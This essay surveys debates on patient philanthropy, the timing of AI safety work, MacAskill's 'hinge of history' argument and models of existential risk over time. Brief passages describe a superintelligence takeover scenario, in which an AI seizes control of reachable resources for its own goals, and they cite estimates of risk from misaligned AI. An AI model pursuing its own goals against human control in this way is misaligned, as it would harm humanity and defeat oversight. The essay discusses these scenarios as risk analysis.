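Trammell tested the argument on a very unpromising use of the money. In his example, the fund is given away 279 years from now, when poverty has ended, to investors 250 times richer than a typical investor in a rich country today. At 4.4% a year, the fund has grown 165,000-fold by then. If a dollar does 1/250 as much good for someone 250 times richer, the fund does 660 times as much good as the original sum would do for one of today's investors. By Trammell's calculation, that is slightly more good than the original sum would do for the world's poorest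 people today. He did not recommend the plan, which fails if extra money stops improving people's lives at some level of wealth, or if helping the worst off matters more in itself.

Whether to give now or later also depends on what other donors spend. The first clinic in a district usually saves more lives than the tenth, so money does the most good when few others are spending. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) argues that a patient donor has to consider how her spending changes what less patient funders do. If she pays for a clinic this year that an impatient donor was about to build, he can keep his money, and her gift has partly replaced his. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) showed that in the simplest cases only impatient donors spend early and only patient donors spend later. Impatient donors benefit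 from moving first because they get the early projects they want and leave the later ones for others to fund.

Trammell applied this reasoning to COVID-19 in March 2020. He expected most of the damage to come within a few years, and governments and impatient donors were already willing to pay to reduce it. He thought patient donors should wait until they could fund more substantial preparation for similar crises, or until a crisis threatened unusually long-lasting harm. Extinction would do the most lasting harm, so by the same reasoning patient donors should spend early if their money would make extinction less likely.

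He was suspicious, though, of how often people decide their own cause is uniquely urgent. Supporters of aid, animal welfare and work on existential risk had all found reasons to spend immediately. Even a donor who is sure this century is decisive may have reason to save, because the decisive year might not come until 2057.

Trammell had earlier put more weight on learning than on interest. In *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (Trammell, 2018), he wrote that nobody had a good way to forecast the long-run effects of their actions, and that for most effective altruists this should outweigh every other consideration. Two centuries ago a donor could not have known that handing out bed nets would prevent malaria. Learning raises *k*, possibly above 1. Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, replied that donors in the 1950s, 60s and 70s had tried to prevent nuclear war and eliminate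 smallpox, and both still look like good choices.

### Franklin's bequests

Benjamin Franklin made the best-known attempt to save charitable funds for centuries. According to Hanson's *Parable of the Multiplier Hole*, he got the idea from a French author who mocked American optimism in 1785 with a story about a man who leaves money to grow for 500 years before it goes to charity. When Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities had to lend the money at low interest to young married tradesmen, spend none of it for 100 years, and keep most of it in trust for 200 (Billy Penn, 2023).

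*The Last Page* gives Franklin's forecasts. He expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a century, which is what £1,000 becomes at 5% a year. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works, and the remaining £31,000 would grow to £4,061,000 by the end of the second century.

Mental Floss puts the final sums at $4.5 million in Boston and $2 million in Philadelphia. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) gives the same total, $6.5 million, for 1991, compared with the $36 million Franklin had forecast. *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, 1990) reported only about $520,000 for Philadelphia. That may have been the city's own share, since Franklin left about three-quarters of the final sum to the state.

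Several things slowed the growth. Borrowers defaulted in the mid-nineteenth century, according to Time's *Ben's Bad Calculation*, and the decline of apprenticeships left fewer of the tradesmen Franklin had in mind. Trammell adds that Boston put money into low-return municipal bonds. The use of the money also changed, and between 1960 and 1990 Boston's fund lent to more than 7,000 medical students. These loans arguably served Franklin's purpose of helping young people start their working lives, but medical students were not the people he named.

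Hanson calculates that, after inflation, Philadelphia's fund grew 35-fold and Boston's 76-fold, or about 2% a year. These figures understate the return because they omit what the cities took out after the first century. In 1907, for example, $133,076 of the $172,350 in Philadelphia's fund went to the Franklin Institute. Nobody knows how much more expensive doing good became over the two centuries, but if it became 50 times more expensive, the surviving money alone would score 0.7 on the test in Philadelphia and 1.5 in Boston. Trammell thinks Franklin may have done more good than he would have by spending the money at once, though not an astronomical amount.

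Franklin's funds lasted, but Trammell also described the Holdeen trust, which was meant to pay out to the founder's descendants after a thousand years. The founder's children sued after his death, arguing in part that the trust would otherwise take over the world, and a judge let them have the money.

### Objections to waiting for centuries

Holdeen's children found the most obvious weakness in the plan, which is that other people can take the money. A constant risk of this weakens the argument for saving only somewhat. If a fund has a 1% chance of being lost each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century, but its expected annual return falls just from 7% to about 6%. A risk that rises as the fund grows is a more serious objection. At 7% a year, $10 billion becomes $8.68 trillion in a century, and a government would be unlikely to overlook a private fund of that size.

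Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, thinks it practically certain that governments would ban such funds if they grew as the arithmetic implies, and that the funds would threaten democracy if governments didn't. Bouchard also repeats Thorstad's remark that patient philanthropy is already illegal in most Western democracies. That seems too strong for the United States, where foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets every year but trusts, according to Trammell, need not. The rule still limits foundations severely. One that earned 7% and paid out 5% would grow about fivefold in a century, compared with almost 870-fold without the payments.

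The people in charge may also change their aims, a problem known as value drift. A donor can try to prevent this with strict instructions, but her own values may need to change. Wiblin pointed out that the original charter of the Rhodes Scholarships limited them to white Christian men. Jason, a commenter on Bouchard's post, preferred to give trustees some discretion so that they could spend the money early if they saw trouble coming. That discretion would also let them spend it on something the donor would have hated.

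Bouchard's own two arguments concern the people the money is supposed to help. In the first, a philanthropist can give $10 billion to poor people today or invest it for a century and then give them the proceeds. If they invested today's gift in the same shares, they would have the same $8.68 trillion at the end and would have controlled it throughout. If they bought food and medicine instead, they presumably preferred to. Some purchases also earn high returns. David T, another commenter, cited trials in which a tin roof returned at least 19% a year because the family no longer had to replace its roof every two years.

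Trammell replied that donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, even if this means being more patient than the people themselves would like. The commenter groundsloth expanded on this, arguing that if the people who most need the money will live three generations from now, giving it to their great-grandparents is a poor way to reach them, because each generation spends some of it. Bouchard considered this paternalistic. The disagreement is partly over whether a living woman's choice to feed her family should count for more than the interests of descendants who cannot yet choose anything. It also depends on whether those descendants will be poor. If a transition makes them rich, the donor will have withheld food from hungry people to give shares to people who are already well off.

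The second argument compares how many lives $10 billion could save now and in a century. GiveWell estimated the cost of saving a life at $3,000 to $5,500, so $10 billion would save at least 1.8 million lives now. If the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is today, saving a life in them might cost $7.5 million in a century. The money, grown to $8.68 trillion, would then save about 1.16 million lives, or 36% fewer. On the test, *R* is 868 and *k* is about 1/1,364, so their product is about 0.64.

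Bouchard acknowledges that the result depends heavily on how fast poor countries grow. If saving a life cost $4 million in 2126, waiting would be better. Trammell also pointed out that his argument is not specific to a delay of 100 years. If the cost of saving a life rose by 2% a year after 2126 while investments still earned 7%, ten more years would raise the score from 0.64 to 1.03. Waiting would then be slightly better if the fund were almost certain to last. But if a longer delay always looks better, trustees need some other reason ever to spend the money. In Trammell's model, they should start spending once patient donors provide a large share of the funding for the people they want to help.

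Jason imagined a supporter of gay rights in 1900 and argued that money spent then might have achieved little, so it would have been better to save it until public opinion began to shift. Bouchard also objected to this, replying that opinion shifts because earlier campaigners work on it. A late donor who pays for the final victory may look very effective only because she has not counted what they spent. Bouchard is right about who deserves the credit, but saving could still be the best use of the donor's own money if the others will campaign whatever she does, though her plan fails if they would all wait too.

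### Work cannot be saved

Labour, unlike money, cannot be saved directly. A researcher who takes this year off cannot do two years of work next year. She can only turn her time into something that lasts, such as savings, skills or new colleagues. The philosopher Toby Ord considered this in a 2014 essay on when to do work on reducing existential risk.

Ord argued that we see distant threats less clearly than near ones. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safe, only to find that engineers built a different kind, that another threat was greater, or that AI companies would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

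Other work is worth more when done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner wastes less effort. A degree taken at 20 can be used for longer than one taken at 50. Recruitment can grow like an investment, and Ord thought one early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, like building the floors of a skyscraper, so a large team cannot always make up for a late start.

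Ord therefore recommended that people concerned with existential risk spend more of the next decade setting direction and building capacity, and leave more of the specific research for later. He allowed for some early research to find out whether a risk was credible and to win academic respect for the field. The advice assumed that there was plenty of time, since a programme that takes ten years to train people would not help with a danger that arrives in eight. In a survey he cited, the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the leading researchers said 2050.

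*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work for human-level AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. Only people working now can prepare for an early arrival, whereas many others will have time to prepare for a late one. Cotton-Barratt assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of research therefore helps ten times as much when the total will be 10 years as when it will be 100.

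In his first model, the value of work on early AI relative to work on late AI is the product of three ratios:

(probability of early AI ÷ probability of late AI) × (relevance of today's work to early AI ÷ its relevance to late AI) × (total work on late AI ÷ total work on early AI)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the three ratios from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought early AI much less likely. The estimates varied widely. Those for the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, which would put the product anywhere between about 0.5 and 10.

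Cotton-Barratt's second model assumed that work attracts more work, so that anyone who enlarges a field by 1% today leaves it 1% larger when the problem arrives. This removes much of the advantage of preparing for early AI. Under the median estimates, work on early AI was about two-thirds as valuable as work on late AI. He thought the truth lay between the two models and tentatively concluded that the field should do more to prepare for an early arrival. He also recognized that people might avoid this work because, if AI comes late, someone who spent twenty years preparing for an early arrival will probably look as though she wasted them.

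The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* later examined when to spend money on AI safety and concluded that funders should probably spend more now. Savings and labour also depend on each other. A donor who invests for twenty years before funding safety research will need experienced researchers to hire, and somebody has to pay for their training while her money grows.

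## 2019 to 2025: The dispute over whether this is the most influential time

In the 2010s, writers mostly estimated *k*, the good that a unit of resources does later relative to now, from the cost of helping poor people. Someone who wants to protect the far future needs a different estimate, which MacAskill (2019) tried to provide in the post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* Many longtermists he knew seemed to him to put the chance that their own century was the most influential ever above 30%. He put it between 0.1% and 1%, though he called that range made-up and unstable. He turned the post into a paper in 2020, and the paper became a book chapter in 2022.

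### How influentialness bears on saving

One time is more influential than another if a unit of resources would do more good when people spend it directly at that time. Money is hard to compare across thousands of years, so in 2019 MacAskill suggested a megajoule of usable energy as the unit. The energy could come from grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

The measure is how much good people could do, whether or not they do it. MacAskill imagines someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of politics. She was highly influential even if she kept quiet. Influence also depends on what people know. A hunter-gatherer might have been able to change the course of history, but if she had no way of finding this out, her time was pivotal without being influential. A later period with worse opportunities can therefore be more influential if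 people then understand their opportunities better. If a donor has a 60% chance of choosing the right project and her successor has an 80% chance, she should pass the money on even if almost a quarter of it is lost on the way.

At a 5% return, savings grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the money is sure to survive, a donor who spends it now has to believe that a dollar does at least 17,000 times as much good today as it would then. The required multiple is much smaller if her influence depends on her share of the world's wealth, as it may in politics, where rival campaign budgets grow too. If investment returns exceed economic growth by one percentage point, that share grows only about sevenfold in 200 years.

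An enormously influential present is therefore not enough to justify spending, because the year 2200 may be more influential still.

### Two views that put the hinge in the present

MacAskill knew of two views that would make this the hinge of history. One is Sagan and Parfit's view that humanity is living through a time of perils, provided that people can do more to prevent extinction now than they could later.

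The other is that a lock-in of values is coming soon. In the version MacAskill associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, a single event, an intelligence explosion lasting perhaps days or weeks, settles almost everything about the far future. It produces an AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined, which can then use every star it can reach for its own goals. If people manage to control the AI, their preferences will decide what happens.

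If this account of superintelligence is right, a graph of influentialness over a million years would stay near zero except for one spike at the present. MacAskill allows that people before the spike could matter too, by preventing an earlier extinction or shaping the values of those who live through the lock-in. He still finds such a spike astonishing, and he argues that anyone who cannot believe in it has to reject the account.

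### A very low starting probability

MacAskill's main argument begins with a prior, the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence. He sets it with Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which a person should reason as if she were chosen at random from everyone who ever lives. For example, if all she knows is that she is one of Scotland's 5.4 million people, her chance of being among the hundred funniest is 100 in 5.4 million.

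The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. If a billion people live in each century, ten thousand trillion people are still to come. If humanity also settled a thousandth of the hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, with as many people around each star, the total would be about a trillion trillion, or 10<sup>24</sup>. The chance of being among the million most influential of them is 10<sup>6</sup> ÷ 10<sup>24</sup>, or one in a million trillion, which is roughly the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance is one in 100 million.

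Evidence can raise a low prior. The Bayes factor measures its strength by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the new odds, so moving from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a factor of about 10 million. A factor of 100 counts as decisive. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance has a factor of about 3, so reaching 10 million would take about fifteen such trials, all independent and all in agreement. In 2020 the case for the hinge consisted of informal arguments about future technology, which few outsiders had examined closely.

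A claim with a very low prior can still be believable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack has about one chance in 10<sup>68</sup>, yet someone who deals out the cards rightly believes the order she sees. MacAskill's further point is that the hinge claim is "fishy". If the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of each suit, she should suspect that nobody shuffled them, because that is fairly plausible and would make perfect order likely. A jumbled order has no such alternative explanation. Someone who concludes that she lives at the most important moment in history should likewise suspect her reasoning, because poor reasoning could easily have led her there.

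He gives several reasons for this suspicion. Events close to us look larger than distant ones. People who want more work on preventing extinction would be glad if others thought the risk was high, which may bias their judgement. Li Si made a similar claim about his own time in ancient China, when he urged the ruler of Qin to crush the feudal lords at once and called it "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

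In the 2019 post, MacAskill quantifies this suspicion. He assumes that this century would certainly look like the hinge if it were, and guesses that it would still have a one in 100 chance of looking like it if it weren't. He considers this cautious, since people could have had the same impression in the time of Buddha, Jesus or Mohammed, during the Reformation, or in either world war. The Bayes factor is then at most 100, which raises his 2019 prior for this century from one in 100,000 to at most one in 1,000. A more persuasive argument about AI would raise the probability further only if people in ordinary centuries were less likely to find one like it.

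One commenter pointed out that people have also failed to recognize special times. Lucretius and Isaac Newton both explained away the inventions of their age by supposing that humanity was young or had recently started again, and so was catching up. MacAskill answered that occasionally missing a special time does not make a low probability high.

### Short futures and long ones

In 2019 William MacAskill estimated that humanity could expect about a million more centuries, and he divided one by that number to get his prior that this century is the most influential. He then raised the result tenfold because earlier centuries have more people after them to influence. In a comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, William Kiely showed that MacAskill should have divided one by each possible number of centuries first, then averaged the results weighted by their probability.

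In one of Kiely's examples, humanity has a 10% chance of dying out this century and a 90% chance of lasting exactly 1,000 centuries. The average is about 900 centuries, so the original method gives this century about a 1 in 900 chance of being the most influential one left. But if this century is the last, it is certain to be the most influential one left, so the correct prior is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000, or 10.09%. MacAskill agreed that he had got this wrong.

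Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, makes the same objection to the paper. Let *N* be the number of present and future people, in millions. The prior for being among the million most influential is the expected value of 1/*N*, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the expected value of *N*. Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. In that case *N* is 7,700, so this possibility alone adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or one in 77,000, to the prior. That is at least thirteen orders of magnitude more than one in a million trillion.

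Mogensen also thinks that MacAskill's version of the hinge claim differs from Parfit's, because it states that an astronomical number of people will live. Anyone who knew that it was true would know that humanity survives, and would have no reason to hurry to prevent extinction. But Parfit thought the period was decisive because survival was in doubt. Mogensen proposes requiring only that the expected number of future people be astronomical, which is compatible with a serious risk of extinction soon.

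The correction changes little if humanity has a long future. Nearly all of the one in 77,000 comes from the possibility that everyone dies with the present generation. The possibility of a trillion trillion people contributes about one in a million trillion, as before. Similarly, in Kiely's example, 10 of the 10.09 percentage points come from extinction this century. A century that is the most influential because no others follow it may also offer few opportunities to make a difference.

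MacAskill replied to Kiely that longtermists should set their prior on the assumption that the future will be large, since most of what they could achieve lies in large futures. Kiely answered that the size of the future may depend on what people do. If people could overcome a danger just ahead but save their money instead, the future will turn out to be small even though they could have made it large.

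Kiely is right by MacAskill's definition. Influentialness counts the good that people could do, so a donor cannot set aside the short futures, which include the ones she might have prevented. Mogensen's thirteen orders of magnitude may give her a reason to act, depending on whether anybody can avert the extinction in question. She cannot learn this from a prior, so she has to study the particular dangers.

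### Living near the beginning

Toby Ord objected to the prior on different grounds in a comment on the 2019 post. He argued that the decisive moment is more likely to come early than late, because extinction and lock-in can each happen only once. Similarly, a vase is more likely to break in its first year on a shelf than in its hundredth, because it will probably have broken before then.

Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in *n* periods a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a decisive event in the coming century is one in 2,002. But about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so measuring history in lives instead of years raises the chance to about 5%. Ord prefers a variant of the rule that gives 2.5%. He thought the available evidence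 could easily push either figure above 10%.

MacAskill replied that the rule gives absurd results for a claim such as "I am the most influential person ever". If exactly three people will ever live, their chances of being the most influential add up to only three-quarters, though one of them must be. Ord said he would use the rule only for events that rule out later ones. He also conceded that the rule had a poor record, since it gave humanity only one chance in 2,001 of reaching the present without a decisive event.

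Both priors have serious faults, and they differ by a factor of thousands before anyone considers the evidence about AI or engineered plagues. MacAskill had expected the main disagreement to be over that evidence and was surprised that it was over the prior.

Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, argued that MacAskill was suspicious of the wrong thing. If humanity has a long future, it is strange that we are among the first people. But we do seem to be early, and it is not strange for some early period to be influential. Few of the people who ever work for a huge company are among its first hundred employees, but those hundred often have a large influence on it.

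Shlegeris also thought MacAskill's reasoning implied that the risk of extinction must be tiny merely because the future could be long. He argued that it would be more sensible to start from the evidence that the risk is substantial and infer that the future will be short unless the risk falls. MacAskill replied in *The outside-view argument (in response to your first argument)* that his argument implies nothing about the size of the risk this century. He said people could lack influence because the risk will stay high for many centuries, because it will be higher later, or because they cannot reduce it or don't know how. He agreed that being early matters but wanted to treat it as evidence rather than build it into the prior.

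The paper discusses two such pieces of evidence, and MacAskill takes both seriously. One is that everyone lives on a single planet. Humanity is still small compared with what it may become, so any given sum is an unusually large share of total resources. A message can also reach almost anyone at once, whereas a message sent across the galaxy would take 100,000 years to arrive.

The other is rapid growth. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth has to slow down. If particular inventions decide humanity's future, the decisive one will probably arrive while people are inventing things quickly. Even someone who sees only a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually high growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls in the present 10,000 years.

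These considerations greatly narrow the range of times that could be the most influential, but they apply almost as well to the year 2300 as to today, since humanity may remain on Earth for thousands of years. MacAskill therefore thought these considerations could support saving for a later century within that period.

Still, MacAskill wrote in 2019 that even a 0.1% chance that the hinge is now might be enough for longtermists to put significant resources into the work that would be best if that were true. Another commenter went further, suggesting that perhaps people should drop everything and work on the danger if the evidence puts the chance at 1% this decade and nobody expects it to be that high again for a thousand years. MacAskill found it hard to imagine being so confident about the next 99 decades. He recommended that some altruists work on immediate threats while others prepare for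 a later hinge.

### The argument from 1600

MacAskill also argues, without relying on a prior, that later people should be more influential than we are. People have become more influential over time, mainly because they know more, and their knowledge will probably keep growing.

MacAskill asks what a well-educated European in 1600 should have done with money meant for the long-run future. She believed that witches could summon storms and that werewolves lived in Belgium. She thought slavery was natural and did not know how long humanity might last. He would much rather she had passed the money on to us. People in 2400 may feel the same about us, since we don't know how well civilisation would recover from a disaster, or how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

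But better knowledge helps only if people can still use it. If extinction or lock-in comes this century, the wiser people of 2400 will either not exist or be unable to change anything, and money saved for them will come too late. The argument from 1600 should therefore persuade only people who do not expect such an event soon.

Carl Shulman doubted that influentialness had risen in recent decades. In the 2019 post, MacAskill had claimed that altruists a few decades ago would not have thought of the risks from AI or engineered germs. Shulman pointed out that Alan Turing and other pioneers had discussed machines more intelligent than people, and that scientists had long feared germ warfare. An altruist in 1960 could have worked on these problems almost alone, and each of the first few researchers in a field usually achieves more than the thousandth. MacAskill accepted that his claim was "at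 least too strong, and probably just wrong". If crowding matters as much as Shulman thinks, each new donor's influence can fall even as knowledge grows.

Mogensen has several objections to the argument from 1600. The argument requires us to be more influential than everyone who lived before us, which the self-sampling assumption also makes very improbable. Mogensen also finds it odd to call past people less influential when they shaped everything we can do. MacAskill can do so only because his measure of influence excludes investment, and Mogensen cannot tell which actions count as investment.

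MacAskill counts both saving money and spending time to recruit impartial altruists as investment. Yet he suggests that people in 1600 may have had a good direct opportunity to shape lasting values through religious institutions. By this division, persuading a town to give up torture would be spending and persuading it to care about all humanity would be investing, though both might matter mainly to later generations. If investment instead meant any action whose benefits are distant, it would include everything longtermists do for the far future, even preventing extinction, and they would have no choice between spending and investing.

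The measure is also unclear about whose beliefs matter. MacAskill says we should judge past opportunities by our own probabilities. By that standard, a woman in 1600 could have done enormous good with a discovery she had never heard of, so her ignorance did not reduce the good she could have done. Her moral errors did not reduce it either, but only made her less likely to choose well. Mogensen suggests asking how much good, judged by our beliefs and values, she would have done if she had tried to do the most good according to her own. This fits most of what MacAskill says, but it leaves the distinction between spending and investing as unclear as before.

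Mogensen's last objection is that MacAskill looks only at how much good spending does at each date, when he needs to compare spending with investing. Suppose that a unit of resources spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1600, 10 in 1900 and 100 today, and that investing it at each date did exactly as much good as spending it. Influentialness would have risen a hundredfold, but we would have no reason to save now.

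The two could stay equal through such a rise only if most savings never reached the people they were meant for, because money that grew and survived until a more influential time would do more good then than at the start. The objection therefore depends on *s*, the chance that resources survive and still serve their purpose. From 1600 to today that chance was surely small, so even someone who knew then that we would be wiser might have done more good by feeding her neighbours.

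### The possibility of a simulation

In 2019 MacAskill also made an argument that he left out of the paper. Future people might run detailed computer simulations of their ancestors, and the simulated people would not know they were simulated. The people running the simulations would probably choose decisive periods most often, just as historians write more about the industrial revolution than about Indonesia in the fourth century. Anyone who seems to live at the hinge of history should therefore think she is more likely to be in a simulation. If she is, preventing extinction matters much less, because her world may end soon anyway and its makers can start another.

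One commenter turned this into a calculation. Before looking at the evidence, he gave a 0.1% chance that now is the hinge, a 10% chance that we are in a simulation and a 1% chance that the arguments for the hinge are convincing but wrong. Each would explain equally well why this seems to be a pivotal time. Dividing each figure by their total of 11.1% gives the simulation a probability of about 90%, bad arguments 9% and the hinge 1%. The result depends almost entirely on the initial guess about simulations. If that guess is 0.1%, the simulation gets only 8%, and bad arguments become by far the most likely explanation. MacAskill himself preferred the more ordinary explanation that some of the arguments are weak.

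The same commenter recommended a paper by the writer Brian Tomasik, *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, which uses this possibility to compare near-term with long-term help. If a person has many simulated copies, they will tend to choose as she does, so when she helps a neighbour, they do too. But only the original can affect the far future. Suppose that helping a neighbour does 1 unit of good and work to prevent extinction does a billion. With a million copies, near-term help does about a million units, so work to prevent extinction does only about a thousand times as much good. With a trillion copies, helping the neighbour does more good.

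Seeming to live just before the Singularity would then be a reason to help people now, but by helping those nearby who are ill or poor. This assumes that simulated neighbours can suffer. It also depends on how many simulations there are compared with the number of future people. In Shulman's hypothetical example, a pivotal generation affects 10<sup>60</sup> future people and its lives are simulated 10<sup>50</sup> times, so the far future still matters far more. Nobody has a good way to estimate either number, or knows whether such simulations are possible.

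### MacAskill's change of view

In March 2025 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he had changed his mind. He had been sceptical because he took the outside view, reasoning that it would be very surprising to live at the crucial moment and that technology, which had advanced at a steady pace for a century, would probably continue to do so. The inside view looks at how a particular process works. In February 2020, someone who followed the exponential growth of coronavirus infections could see that life was about to change dramatically, even though a long run of ordinary years suggested otherwise.

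MacAskill had been informally checking which approach predicted better. He thought some people who used the inside view had been consistently right about the pandemic, the date of a vaccine, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. Some of them had bet on their forecasts and earned far higher returns than the market. He regretted not keeping a formal record, and without one it is hard to know how many detailed forecasts failed and were forgotten. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, did not share many of his new views.

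The evidence about AI had changed as well. By 2025 AI systems did fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, and researchers had documented rapid growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. MacAskill took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by an intelligence explosion. He also said that the automation of AI research was in sight, and the figures from Anthropic show that it has since partly happened.

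His remaining reason helps to show why the hinge would fall in this century rather than a later one. The earlier case could not show this, which was its weakest point. Investment in AI is growing from a tiny part of the economy to a large one. If it rises from 0.1% of the world's output to 10%, it will have grown a hundredfold relative to the economy, which it can never do again. Progress towards human-level AI should therefore be unusually fast over these five to ten years.

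These reasons are not enough to overcome the prior he used in 2019. To get from one in 100,000 to one in ten, he would have to believe that people would find equally convincing evidence in fewer than about one in 11,000 ordinary centuries. A few good forecasts about infections and solar panels cannot show that. Starting from Ord's prior of 5%, a Bayes factor of about 2 would be enough to reach one in ten. The change of view therefore makes most sense for someone who has also given up the very low prior.

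A decade can be unusual for AI without being unusual for donors, since money and talent may enter the field as fast as the technology advances. But MacAskill had an example of how much a few early people could do. He attended seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and found them frustrating, because he expected such speculative work to have little impact. By 2025 he thought the work had been enormously influential, and he had moved his own research to preparing for human-level AI.

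## 2020 to 2025: Models of how catastrophic risk is spread over time

MacAskill began to take an early transition seriously because of evidence about AI. Whether the years before it are the best time to help depends partly on how existential risk changes afterwards. Between 2020 and 2025, several philosophers and economists built simple models to work this out.

### Dangers that last and dangers that people face once

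In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk lasts as long as some condition does, so the total danger grows with time. For example, as long as nobody can deflect a large asteroid, every century brings another chance that one will hit. A step risk comes with a single change, and people face it once. For a patient with a weak heart, living with the condition is a state risk and the operation to repair it is a step risk. If she delays the operation for a year, she lives with the condition for longer, and the operation becomes safer only if her surgeon improves in the meantime.

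If humanity runs a 10% risk once, it has a 90% chance of surviving, however long the future is. If it runs the same risk every century, its chance of surviving 20 centuries is only 12%.

Economists often assume a constant risk when deciding how much weight to give the distant future. The Stern Review, a report on climate change for the British government, put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year. In *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), a reply to Thorstad, Matthew Rendall points out that at this rate humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving a century, which he finds plausible, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which he thinks far too low. A constant rate treats every danger as a state risk, but superintelligent AI might kill everyone when it arrives, and if humanity survives that, much of the danger may be over. Rendall allows that some would remain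 unless a benign AI gained a permanent advantage over all its rivals.

Ord, a philosopher, published the best-known estimates of present risk in *The Precipice* (2020), where he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. According to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, about 10 percentage points of this came from AI that does not share human aims. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen man-made dangers added about 3 points each. Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* that Ord put all natural dangers combined at only one in 10,000. These figures are Ord's considered guesses. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction by 2100.

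By Ord's estimates, AI accounts for about three-fifths of total existential risk. If AI is a step risk, most of the risk he estimated would end after the transition to advanced AI. Engineered pathogens are more like a state risk, because the danger lasts as long as people can make them and nobody can reliably stop them.

### The value of one safer century

Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed a model in which the value of preventing extinction now depends heavily on later risk. Thorstad (2022) used this model in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* to argue that a high risk of extinction can be a reason to care less about preventing it.

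The model gives every century that humanity survives the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The future is therefore worth

*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. She raises the chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*. Surviving is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything after it, a total of *v*/*r*. Her work therefore adds *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, which simplifies to *f* × *v*.

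The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how large the risk is. If the risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and survival is worth 5*v*, so the gain is 0.1*v*. If the risk is 1%, the same cut raises the chance of survival by only 0.1 points, but survival is worth 100*v*, so the gain is still 0.1*v*. When the risk is higher, a proportional cut raises the chance of survival more, but the future it protects is likely to be shorter. Removing one percentage point of risk, however, does ten times as much good when the total risk is 2% as when it is 20%.

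A gain of 0.1*v* is still enormous, since it equals ten more years of life for all of humanity. But no ordinary donor can cut the risk by a tenth. Ten billion people living for a century have a trillion years of life between them, so a donor who cuts the risk by a trillionth of its current level adds one year of life on average. Under constant risk, she has to compare that year with what her money would do against malaria.

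Thorstad tested whether several changes to the model would make preventing extinction much more valuable. Later centuries might be better than this one, with more people living better lives. If the value of a century grew in proportion to the number of centuries from now, a 10% cut in a 20% risk would be worth 0.5*v*. If it grew with the square of that number, the cut would be worth 4.5*v*. If it grew with the cube, as it might if people spread through space in every direction at a steady speed, the cut would be worth about 60*v*. Lower risk makes far more difference: with growth by the square and a risk of 0.2% instead of 20%, the same proportional cut would be worth about 50,000*v*.

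Her work might also protect later centuries. If the risk started at 20% in every century, cutting it by a tenth in all of them would add only about 0.56*v*. Cutting it by nine tenths would add 45*v*.

These differences affect how cost-effective a safety project appears. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) examined Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%. They assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for another million years. One of their three ways of estimating the biological risk gave a cost of $18 to $50 for each year of life saved.

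Thorstad added a 20% risk of extinction each century from all causes, and the cost of saving a year of life rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, because preventing a plague saves fewer years of life if something else is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards. When he also assumed that the money would reduce the biological risk only in the present century, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. The highest of the three estimates of biological risk still gave a cost of $250 to $1,000.

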